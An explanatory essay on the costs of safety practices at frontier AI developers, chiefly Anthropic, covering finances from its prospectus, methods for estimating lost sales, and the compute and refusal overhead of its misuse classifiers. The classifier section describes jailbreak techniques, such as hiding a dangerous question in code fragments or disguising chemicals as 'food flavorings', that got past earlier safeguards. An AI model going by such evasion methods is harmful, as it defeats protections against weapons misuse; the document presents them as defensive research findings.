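# What Specific Safety Practices Cost Frontier AI Developers

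## What counts as the cost of a safety practice

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Their safety practices are the things they do, or decline to do, mainly to reduce the harm their models could cause. For example, they screen requests for signs that a user wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack, delay a model's release while testers examine it, turn some customers away, and protect their models from theft. Each practice requires money, reduces sales or takes time, and whether competition leads developers to weaken these practices depends partly on how large those burdens are.

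Suppose two developers sell models of similar quality, and only one uses safeguards. The other can charge less, release sooner, or answer requests that the careful one refuses. The worry is that customers will drift towards it, and the careful developer will have to choose between dropping its safeguards and losing its market. The strength of that pressure depends on how much the safeguard disadvantages the developer that uses it. If a safeguard adds half a per cent to the price of an answer, a rival can barely undercut it, and a developer that drops the safeguard can hardly blame the competition. A practice that delays a model by six months gives rivals a much larger advantage.

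Anthropic raised a version of this worry in October 2026, in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. It warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ..." (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*). This is weak evidence that any slowing has happened, because companies write risk warnings to cover whatever might go wrong. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) counted 94 pages of them in the prospectus, in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. The warning also doesn't include an estimate of how large the slowdown might be.

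A competitor with lower prices would certainly find customers in this market. Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September 2026, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July, and that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13 per cent in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Many customers evidently pay extra for something they value in Anthropic's models, and a safeguard that doesn't affect that quality may drive few of them away.

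### Spending, sales, time and quality

The most obvious cost of a safety practice is direct spending on salaries for the people who test models, fees to outside evaluators, security for the model weights, and computing. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Some of the computing goes to misuse classifiers, which are separate models or detectors that flag requests or answers likely to help someone cause serious harm. They work during inference, when a trained model is run to answer requests. Engineers express the burden as compute overhead, which is the extra computation as a percentage of what the model needs without the safeguard.

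A developer loses sales when it refuses to serve a customer or a whole country, or when it limits a capability to customers it has vetted, which is called trusted access. It can also lose sales through a classifier's false positives, which are harmless requests flagged as harmful. A biologist whose requests are wrongly flagged too often may take her work elsewhere.

Lost time counts as a cost when a developer waits to release a finished model or to train the next one. Anthropic disclosed that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

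A safety practice can also reduce quality by giving the customer a slower or worse answer. With a fallback, for example, the developer sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

These kinds of cost overlap, so adding them together can count the same loss twice. A delay costs a developer money mostly because sales arrive later or go to a rival, and worse answers cost it money because customers buy less. Time and quality should still be recorded separately, since a developer can often measure a delay in weeks or an overhead in per cent without knowing the effect on sales. "Safety tax" is the usual name for the performance, speed or profit that a developer gives up for safety, compared with what it would have without the practice.

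### How the bill grows, and who pays it

Some costs are fixed and some rise with every request. Take a hypothetical classifier that costs $10 million to build and a tenth of a cent to run on each request. Spread over one billion requests, the building cost is one cent per request. Over a hundred billion, it falls to a hundredth of a cent, while the running cost stays at a tenth. A practice with a high fixed cost therefore weighs most on the smallest competitor. This reverses the worry about undercutting, because the large developer can afford a practice that the newcomer can't.

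Fixed costs can also rise in steps. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them, and a developer takes on new obligations when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's amended prospectus includes a new warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own framework's definition of research progress that AI has dramatically accelerated, which would trigger further safety rules (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

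A developer can pass part of the cost of a safety practice on to its customers. It may raise prices, make people wait, or insist on keeping prompts for safety monitoring when a business wants zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer keeps no record of the customer's prompts and answers. If a classifier blocks a hospital's harmless query and an employee loses an hour of work, that hour is a cost of the practice, but it affects the developer's accounts only if the hospital leaves, buys less or negotiates a lower price.

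Gross cost is what a practice takes in spending and lost sales. Net cost subtracts the revenue the practice brings and the losses it prevents:

net cost = spending + lost sales − revenue gained − losses avoided

Suppose the invented classifier costs $110 million to build and run for a year and drives away sales worth $40 million. Its gross cost is $150 million. If it also wins $60 million of business from banks that insist on such a filter, and prevents lawsuits that would have cost the developer $30 million on average, its net cost is $60 million. (A stricter calculation would count the profit on sales lost and gained, since a developer that turns away an order also saves the computing needed to fill it.) Net cost can fall below zero, in which case even a developer with no interest in safety would adopt the practice. Net cost is what matters for undercutting, but gross cost is much easier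 to find because accounts record spending and not the attacks it prevented.

### How a frontier developer earns and spends

The fullest disclosure of a frontier developer's finances is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and added unaudited third-quarter results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic and some existing holders sold shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

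Three models recur in any account of these costs.

- **Fable** is the first of the four tiers of Claude models, ahead of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, in the list given by Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the day before it set a price range for its shares, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic sets IPO price band at $70-$78*.
- **Mythos** is another Anthropic frontier model, outside those four tiers. Version 5.2 came out together with Fable 5.2, and Anthropic said that it had put both through extensive safety testing and had built extra monitoring tools first.
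- **GPT-6 Astra** comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's most direct competitor. OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026.

Anthropic booked revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times the figure for the same months of 2025. Most of it, 83 per cent according to the Irish Times (2026), comes from businesses that pay per token, a small unit of the text a model processes. This billing method matters a good deal to the cost of safety, because a customer who pays by usage can respond to a refusal by spending the money elsewhere that afternoon, whereas a subscriber has already paid for the month. Muppidi and Hirsch noted that many customers also have no long-term contract. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, roughly $1.7 billion each on average, so one large customer's dislike of a safety practice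 could outweigh complaints from thousands of small ones.

Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80 per cent of the latest quarter's sales came from models less than six months old. This makes delaying a release look expensive, but the figure overstates the lost revenue, because many of those customers would have kept buying the older model if the new one had come late.

Anthropic gave investors one piece of evidence about the effect of price. Its quarterly revenue growth rose from 48 to 132 per cent after it cut the price of a model launched in November 2025. If customers respond that strongly to a price cut, a safeguard that raises prices could lose many sales. But The Irish Times also described a surge in demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, early in 2026, when revenue grew by 88 per cent in February alone. The price cut therefore accounts for only part of the growth, and nobody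 outside the company knows how much.

The spending side is dominated by compute, the chips, servers and data centres on which models run.

| | First half 2025 | First half 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | $16.96bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | about $9.9bn |
| Operating loss | $2.14bn | $0.69bn | $0.57bn |

The half-year figures come from The Indian Express, and the third-quarter revenue and loss come from Rijo. The third-quarter compute figure is the nine-month total of $18.8 billion, from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), minus the first-half figure. The first-half net loss of $80.7 billion, which got more space in headlines, has little to do with running costs. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of it is an accounting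 charge, recorded because Anthropic's notes convert into shares and became more valuable as the company did.

CNN Chile reported that Anthropic rents or buys chips from several suppliers and manages them as a single pool, allocating them wherever it judges them most productive. Anthropic uses the same pool to serve customers and train new models. A safety experiment or classifier takes up capacity that could have gone to either use, so its cost is what that capacity would otherwise have earned. Pooling also makes it hard to isolate the share of compute that goes to safety.

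The cost of an extra hour of computing varies from month to month. Anthropic's commitments for purchases and leases came to about $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*, and it must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it. When chips are idle, running a safeguard on them costs almost nothing extra. When chips are scarce, Anthropic has to rent more at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts. It did so in the third quarter, when short-term compute cost it $5.0 billion. That expense and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme largely explain why an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million, according to the company's own account in Rijo. An average price per chip would misstate the cost of a safeguard both when chips are idle and when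 they are scarce.

News reports often compare a cost with a company's run rate, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, run rate can be much higher than the revenue booked over the past year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, while its revenue over the twelve months to September was $35 billion, according to the newsletter thezvi. A safety practice costing $350 million would be about half a per cent of the first figure and 1 per cent of the second.

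None of these figures shows how much cost a developer is willing to bear. Anthropic could afford a lot, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the share sale, and as a public benefit corporation it has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects. thezvi nonetheless read the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and said, in remarks carried by Hindustan Times, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," but he did not name a sum. The difference in tone is not very surprising, because the prospectus was meant to reassure investors and Amodei's message was meant for everyone else.

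### The same developer without the practice

The cost of a safety practice is the difference between a developer's situation with the practice and what its situation would have been at the same time without it. Comparing the developer with a rival doesn't measure this, because the rival has other models, prices and customers. Comparing the developer with its own past doesn't measure it either, because other things change too. For example, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 per cent in the third. thezvi gave several explanations for the slowdown: users disliked three successive versions of Opus, GPT-6 Astra was impressive, Fable had trouble over data retention, and usage may dip in summer. Only the trouble over data retention could be a cost of safety, and the quarterly totals don't separate its effect from everything else.

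Like any software company, Anthropic would lock its offices and patch its servers even if it gave its model weights no special protection, so only spending beyond that level counts as a safety cost. Practices also interact. If two filters block mostly the same requests, removing either one recovers few sales, but removing both recovers many. Measuring each filter's cost separately and adding the results therefore understates the cost of the pair.

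## How outsiders can estimate a cost

Outsiders almost never see the same developer with and without a safety practice, so they have to assemble the comparison from separate pieces of evidence. A general formula shows which pieces they need:

cost = (revenue exposed × share lost × margin) + direct spending − recovery

- Revenue exposed is what the developer earns, over a stated period, from the customers or requests that the practice affects.
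- The share lost is the fraction of that revenue that disappears because of the practice. Customers who would have left anyway don't count.
- The margin is the fraction of each lost dollar that the developer would have kept, after the expenses it avoids by not making the sale.
- Direct spending covers staff, computing, outside testers and equipment.
- Recovery is lost profit that comes back, because the customer returns later, moves to another of the developer's products, or frees capacity that the developer sells to someone else.

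The result is a gross cost, not a net one, and it counts lost profit instead of lost sales.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, sells $10 billion of AI services a year, about $1 billion of it to security customers. It starts vetting customers before they can use its best model for computer security work. An outsider's central estimate is that Larkfield loses a tenth of its security revenue, or $100 million. At a margain of 70 per cent, that is $70 million of profit. Larkfield recovers half of this profit because some customers settle for its weaker model and others pass the vetting a few months later. The vetting itself costs $20 million. The total cost is $35 million plus $20 million, or $55 million, a little over half a per cent of Larkfield's revenue.

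The outsider is unsure of all these inputs, so each one needs a range. The last column of the table gives the total cost as one input moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Cost if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue exposed | $800m | $1,000m | $1,200m | $48m to $62m |
| Share lost | 2% | 10% | 30% | $27m to $125m |
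| Margin | 60% | 70% | 80% | $50m to $60m |
| Direct spending | $10m | $20m | $30m | $45m to $65m |
| Recovery, as a share of lost profit | 75% | 50% | 25% | $38m to $73m |
| **Total cost** | **$12m** | **$55m** | **$246m** | |

The high total is about twenty times the low one. Each extreme requires every input to err in the same direction, so the true cost probably lies well inside that range. Varying the share lost alone changes the result by $98 million, almost three times as much as varying any other input. It is also the hardest input to observe. Larkfield could look up its direct spending in its accounts, but not how many security customers the vetting had driven away, since some of those who left would have gone anyway and some who never signed up left no record.

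### Measurements by the developer

Developers can measure some costs directly. To find how much computation and delay a classifier adds, engineers run the same requests with it on and off and compare the results. They can count false positives by sending requests they know are harmless. These tests require access to the model and a sample of realistic traffic, so outsiders usually depend on what the developer publishes.

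Such figures can be precise, but each holds only for the model, settings and traffic in the test. A classifier that flags one harmless request in a thousand across all customers might flag one in twenty from biologists. Percentages also depend on the denominator. Anthropic devoted 6 per cent of its computing for AI research and development to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The safety share of its computing for AI-driven research and development was 12 per cent. Safety's share of all Anthropic's computing, including what serves customers, would presumably be below 6 per cent. That week may also not be typical of the year.

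Developers also choose which measurements to publish, and a team that has made a classifier cheaper has more reason to write about it than a team that tried and failed.

None of these tests measures how many customers leave because of a safeguard. A developer could measure the share of revenue lost by applying the safeguard to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves spend. This would leave the other half without the safeguard, which is a good reason not to test the most important safeguards this way.

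### Securities filings and sworn statements

Filings are the best source for revenue and part of the margin, because US law lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus. They are much less useful for estimating safety costs. Anthropic groups its main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. The computing for a misuse classifier probably falls under serving customers, and the work of building it under research and development, but neither is listed separately. Lost sales don't appear at all, because accounts record only completed sales. The Indian Express noted that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research and told investors that the returns on it were unclear.

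The accounts narrow down the margin. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers, and 66 cents after also paying partner fees and marketing. The right figure for the formula depends on which expenses Anthropic stops paying when it loses a sale. If a customer who buys directly from Anthropic leaves, the loss is close to 85 cents on the dollar. If the customer bought through a cloud company that takes a fee, Anthropic no longer pays that fee, so the loss is nearer 66 cents. Anthropic's overall operating margin, which was slightly negative in the third quarter, is the wrong figure in both cases because it includes expenses such as researchers' pay, which stay the same when one customer leaves.

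Companies give courts bolder estimates than they give investors. A company asking a judge for protection usually has to show that it faces serious harm, so a large estimate helps its case. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, but a forecast is hard to prove false, especially if it is a wide range with conditions attached.

A company that sells itself as principled may exaggerate a sacrifice to customers and the public but play it down to investors, who would rather hear that safety costs little. Anthropic gave three accounts of its losses from its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites evidence that Anthropic feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei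 told customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company told investors it "may experience material revenue losses" but gave no amount.

These statements are consistent, because the court figure assumed that the government's ban would take full effect, and the judge had blocked the ban before the company wrote to investors. But quoting only one of them would give a misleading impression of the cost. The message to customers is also an exception to the rule that companies exaggerate their sacrifices to the public, since Anthropic had a reason to reassure customers who might otherwise have left. Outsiders can therefore ask what each audience could do to the company, and which number would make that less likely.

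### Why lost revenue is not lost profit

Revenue and profit can move in opposite directions. According to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its operating profit turned into a loss. The gap between revenue and profit matters most when compute is scarce, and Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic telling investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment".

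A developer with no spare capacity loses almost nothing by turning away a customer who would have spent $1 million if another customer is waiting to buy the same capacity at the same price. If Larkfield were in this position, it would recover 100 per cent of the lost sales, and the vetting would cost only the $20 million of direct spending. A headline about $100 million of lost sales would be accurate, but that figure would be five times the actual cost.

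A shortage of chips lowers the cost of refusing an order but raises the cost of safeguards that use compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion, or almost $7 of sales per dollar of serving cost. A classifier that used $10 million worth of that capacity could therefore displace nearly $70 million of sales if enough customers were waiting. When chips sit idle, the classifier displaces no sales, but refusing an order costs the developer its whole margin on that order.

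This reasoning has limits because the $7 is an average, and the next customer in the queue may be worth less. A refused customer may also sign with a rival and stay there after the shortage ends. The developer would then lose next year's profit from that customer, even though it recovered this year's.

The developer might also have used the capacity for research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that splits its compute between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Customers start with 45 per cent, safety with 5 per cent and capability research with 50 per cent. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Taking 5 percentage points from capability research would then cut its compute by a tenth and slow it by about 5 per cent, while taking the same 5 points from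 customers would remove a ninth of their capacity. An outsider can therefore estimate what the developer gives up as either lost sales or lost research time. A different assumption about research speed would give a different delay.

### Customer-spending panels

A spending panel is a group of businesses whose purchases a data company can follow over time. If businesses spend less on a product after its maker introduces a safety practice, an outsider can use the drop as a first estimate of the share lost. Ramp, which handles card and invoice payments, runs a panel of more than 50,000 US businesses that together spend over $100 billion a year. Because each payment comes with an itemised receipt or bill, Ramp's economists can see what a business bought as well as how much it paid.

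Ramp acknowledges that its customers grow faster and adopt technology more readily than the average American business. A bigger problem is that a few large customers can create or hide an apparent trend. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that one per cent of firms account for 80 per cent of the panel's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. It also revised the figures for those firms after adding more AI vendors.

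An outsider estimating the effect of a safety practice from Ramp's panel of businesses in September 2026 could have found a small gain or a severe loss, depending on the measure. The share of those businesses that paid Anthropic rose by a quarter of a percentage point that month, to 43.8 per cent. Their spending on Anthropic's tokens fell by 13 per cent, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Anthropic's total revenue grew by 4 per cent in the same month, by an analyst's calculation in The Irish Times.

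The differences have ordinary explanations. The count of paying businesses gives a business that spends $12 a month the same weight as one that spends millions. The panel leaves out customers abroad, and it may record a firm that buys Claude through a cloud company as that company's customer. Prices were also falling, so businesses could use more tokens and still pay less. Ramp's economists thought this was the main reason for the weak spending.

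Receipts don't show why customers make their choices, either. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* attributed the slow uptake of Anthropic's Fable 5 to its price, but the lab's lead economist later said that data retention rules had also hurt uptake, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*. A panel can show that customers left and roughly when, but someone has to ask them or find a comparison group to learn why.

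### Before and after a policy change

When a developer starts or stops a practice on a known date, an outsider can compare sales before and after. Attributing the whole change to the practice works badly in a market that changes this fast. Monthly growth in Anthropic's revenue fell from 88 per cent in February 2026 to 4 per cent in September, according to The Irish Times. If Anthropic had introduced a safety practice on 1 September, an analyst who expected September's growth to match February's would have found revenue about 45 per cent lower than expected, and could have blamed the practice for the whole shortfall.

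A better version uses a comparison group that the practice doesn't touch:

effect = change among affected customers − change among unaffected customers

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If Larkfield's sales to security customers fell by 5 per cent after the vetting began, while its sales to everyone else rose by 10 per cent, the estimated effect is a loss of 15 percentage points, rather than the 5 per cent that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

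The calculation assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the vetting. That assumption is easiest to defend if they had already done so for a long time, but few AI products have existed that long. The calculation also exaggerates Larkfield's loss if security customers switch to another Larkfield product whose sales count in the comparison group. The switch lowers sales in one group and raises them in the other, even though Larkfield keeps some of the money.

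Other events may affect only the product subject to the safety rule. According to IBTimes Australia, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June and approved its relaunch on 1 July. OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-5.6 that month, and Anthropic then launched Opus 5, which soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending. Even with a good comparison group, it would be hard to isolate the effect of one safety rule over those two months.

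### Share prices and prediction markets

Investors' reactions offer an estimate of the total cost, including sales that a developer would lose years from now. In an event study, the analyst picks the day on which investors learned of a practice and removes the movement that the wider market would explain:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

Multiplying the abnormal return by the company's market value gives the cost as investors see it.

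This method is mostly too crude for frontier developers. Anthropic has had a share price only since 19 November 2026, and was worth about $1.4 trillion soon afterwards, according to Freedom Bunker. If a practice reduced its profit by $1 billion a year indefinitely, and investors valued each dollar of annual profit at $20, its market value should fall by $20 billion, or 1.4 per cent. A newly listed technology company's shares can move by more than that in a day without any news. A practice as cheap as Larkfield's vetting would move Anthropic's share price by less than 0.1 per cent. OpenAI has no public share price, and Google's also reflects its huge advertising business.

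Before the listing, some evidence came from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as a company's future valuation. thezvi inferred from them that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4 per cent on news of its third-quarter revenue, and thought the fall was small because traders already knew the company had had a poor summer. Prices respond only to surprises, so they may not move when a developer introduces a safeguard it has been promising for a year.

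Over longer periods, too many other causes affect a developer's value. Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, as Yeni Şafak reported, while its growth slowed and rivals cut their prices. Also, if a developer delays a model because it is dangerously capable, investors may conclude that the model is valuable, and the shares could rise even though the delay costs money.

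### Regulators' compliance-cost estimates

Before a government introduces a rule, officials often estimate what companies will spend to comply. They typically multiply the hours of work by an hourly wage, add outside fees, and multiply the sum by the number of companies. If ten developers each needed 2,000 hours of work at $100 an hour and a $300,000 audit every year, the total would be $5 million a year.

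Outsiders can check this arithmetic, unlike a company's unexplained total, but it covers mainly direct spending. A rule that requires 2,000 hours of paperwork might also delay a release by a month, and the delay could easily cost more than the paperwork. The hour estimates often come from the companies themselves, which have reason to inflate them if they oppose the rule, while an agency that wants the rule has reason to keep the total low.

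Officials measure a rule's cost against a baseline of what developers already do, so they count only the extra work the rule creates. If every developer already tests its models for dangerous capabilities, a rule that requires such tests adds almost no work. An official estimate near zero would then be correct, but it would greatly understate what the testing costs.

### A scale for grading estimates

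Estimates from such different sources need a common label for how much evidence stands behind them. Four grades are enough.

| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Someone recorded the quantity directly and published the method | A classifier's compute overhead on a stated set of requests |
| Disclosed | A party with access to the records stated the figure but didn't publish the working | A company's spending on compute in a prospectus |
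| Inferred | Someone calculated the figure from measured or disclosed data, plus assumptions they can state | A share lost, from a spending panel and a comparison group |
| Guessed | An input that strongly affects the result has no data behind it | Revenue lost to a delay, from an assumed number of departing customers |

The grades describe the evidence for a figure, not its likely error. A figure disclosed by a company trying to win a lawsuit may be less accurate than a careful inference. Each grade also applies to only one quantity, so a classifier's overhead can count as measured while its effect on sales remains a guess.

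A company's forecast of its own losses counts as inferred at best, even if made under oath, because its records can't contain a loss that hasn't happened yet. An estimate that combines several inputs gets the grade of the weakest input that could substantially change the result. Larkfield's $55 million would therefore count as guessed even if its direct spending came from audited accounts, because nobody has data on the tenth of security revenue that was supposedly lost.

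## The compute and delay that misuse classifiers add

The computing that a misuse classifier uses is easier to estimate than most safety costs, because engineers can count the text it processes. Anthropic reported that its first generation of classifiers, in January 2025, added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, and that the second, a year later, added about 1 per cent.

### From a request to a streamed answer

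An input classifier processes each user request, usually together with the earlier conversation and any attached documents. The classifier is typically a smaller language model that scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the developer blocks the request.

The main model writes its answer one token at a time and streams it, so the user sees the words as they are written. An output classifier processes each new token and updates its estimate of how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the answer stops partway through.

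A developer could instead hold back every answer until the check is complete, but every user would have to wait. Streaming avoids the wait but lets a little harmful text through. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested Anthropic's system on 10,000 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In 117 cases, the output classifier stopped the answer only after harmful content had appeared.

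Misuse classifiers add computation because they process text that the main model also processes or writes. The delay depends on the design. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, point out that a small input classifier can run alongside the main model, so it need not delay the first word of the answer. A separate output classifier can't start on a token until the main model has produced it, which adds a delay of at least one forward pass (one run of the text through the classifier).

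### The 2025 system

Anthropic's prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks, none of the 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

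Sharma and colleagues then built a version that used less compute from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and adjusted its thresholds to refuse fewer requests. It blocked more than 95 per cent of test jailbreaks, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. It increased inference compute by 23.7 per cent and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

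That rise amounts to 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for the public, reports that it was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The true effect could also be 0.76 points, twice the estimate, because a symmetrical margin of error that includes zero must also include that value.

The 0.38-point figure also covers only chemical weapons. Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. When the researchers used a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 per cent, so a developer that guards against more dangers should expect more refusals.

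The researchers calculated the 23.7 per cent rather than measuring it on hardware, so it counts as inferred on the scale above. They applied Anthropic's list prices for each model to 1,000 exchanges, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The input classifier processed 97 per cent of the tokens that the two classifiers handled, so almost all the overhead came from processing long prompts a second time. The percentage overhead would be smaller for customers who send short prompts and receive long answers. List prices also include profit, so if Anthropic's margins differed between the models, the ratio of prices would differ from the ratio of computing.

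### The 2026 system

Anthropic has since replaced that design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could defeat it by scattering a dangerous question through pieces of computer code, or by having the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". Neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. The researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but used 50 per cent more compute than the two earlier classifiers combined.

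Arranging the classifiers in two stages reduced this overhead. A small classifier screened all traffic and passed only the exchanges it flagged to a larger one. Its flags led to a closer check rather than a refusal, so many false alarms were acceptable at this stage.

In the final version, a linear probe replaced the small classifier. As a language model processes text, it produces activations, internal numbers that it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. For example, a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

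| System | Classifier compute (old pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The compute column compares the classifiers with one another, not with the model they guard. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1 per cent of the model's compute if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4. This is plausible, since 3.5 per cent of the earlier 23.7 per cent is 0.8 per cent. But the refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a month of traffic on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the two figures don't describe the same deployment.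 The same classifier adds a larger percentage overhead to a model that uses less compute. If a model used a fifth as much compute as Opus 4, the overhead would be nearer 5 per cent.

The table also gives the older design a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent, about a fifth of the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite both numbers without reconciling them, but differences in method may explain the gap. The 0.073 per cent belongs to a rebuilt version of the old design, which they tuned to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The 2025 team allowed up to 0.5 extra percentage points on WildChat conversations with several turns, and up to 5 per cent on those with one. The 0.073 per cent also comes from the system's first week on live traffic, presumably a far larger sample than 5,000 conversations. It seems to count individual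 queries, which would give a lower rate than counting conversations, because a conversation with several queries has several chances to trigger a refusal.

Anthropic advertises an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05. Measured against the rebuilt system, the drop is about a third, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its security advantage over them is also uncertain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, against two in 226,000 for the exchange classifier, and these counts are too small to show which system is more secure. There is much better evidence that the final version needs less computing, about a fortieth of what the exchange classifier uses.

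### Where the saving comes from

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the formula for a two-stage system:

average cost = c1 + p × c2

Here c1 is the compute that the first check uses to screen each request, c2 is the larger amount that the second check uses per request, and p is the share of requests that go on to the second check.

Let the expensive check cost 1 unit. In the version with a small classifier at the front, the cheap check cost about a third of a unit and sent on about 10 per cent of traffic:

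0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

Running the expensive check on everything would cost 1, so the arrangement saves 57 per cent. The cheap check makes up 77 per cent of what remains, which matches the published share. With a probe at the front, c1 is close to zero and p was about 5.5 per cent:

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is 7.9 times less than 0.433, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a reduction of roughly eight times.

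The formula fits the earlier step less well. Moving from a single exchange classifier to two stages cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but most of that came from a newer, more efficient version of the large classifier, which accounted for a factor of 3. The two-stage arrangement accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, while the formula predicts 2.3. Rounding in the published inputs may explain the gap.

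With a small classifier at the front, the added compute could never fall below a third of a unit, however few requests reached the more compute-intensive second check. With a probe, the added compute is almost proportional to p. A developer whose customers include many biologists would send more traffic to the second check and use proportionally more compute. Strictly, p should be a share of text rather than requests. If suspicious conversations are twice as long as average, the second check uses twice as much compute as the formula gives.

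### The overhead in dollars

For a developer that would spend $1 billion a year on inference without classifiers, an overhead of 23.7 per cent adds $237 million a year, and an overhead of 1 per cent adds $10 million.

Anthropic's $2.38 billion bill for serving customers in the first half of 2026 already includes whatever classifiers the company was running, so their part of it is:

classifier cost = bill × overhead ÷ (1 + overhead)

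At 1 per cent, this gives about $24 million for the half-year, or 0.14 per cent of revenue. At 23.7 per cent, it gives $456 million, or 2.8 per cent of revenue and about two-thirds of the operating loss. Both results assume that the whole bill was for inference and that all traffic went through the classifiers, so they probably overstate the cost. But they leave out the sales lost when chips are scarce and the classifiers use some of them.

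A rival that ran no classifiers would therefore have had a real price advantage over a developer using the 2025 system, but could undercut one using the 2026 system by only a little.

### Confining expensive safeguards to the riskiest actions

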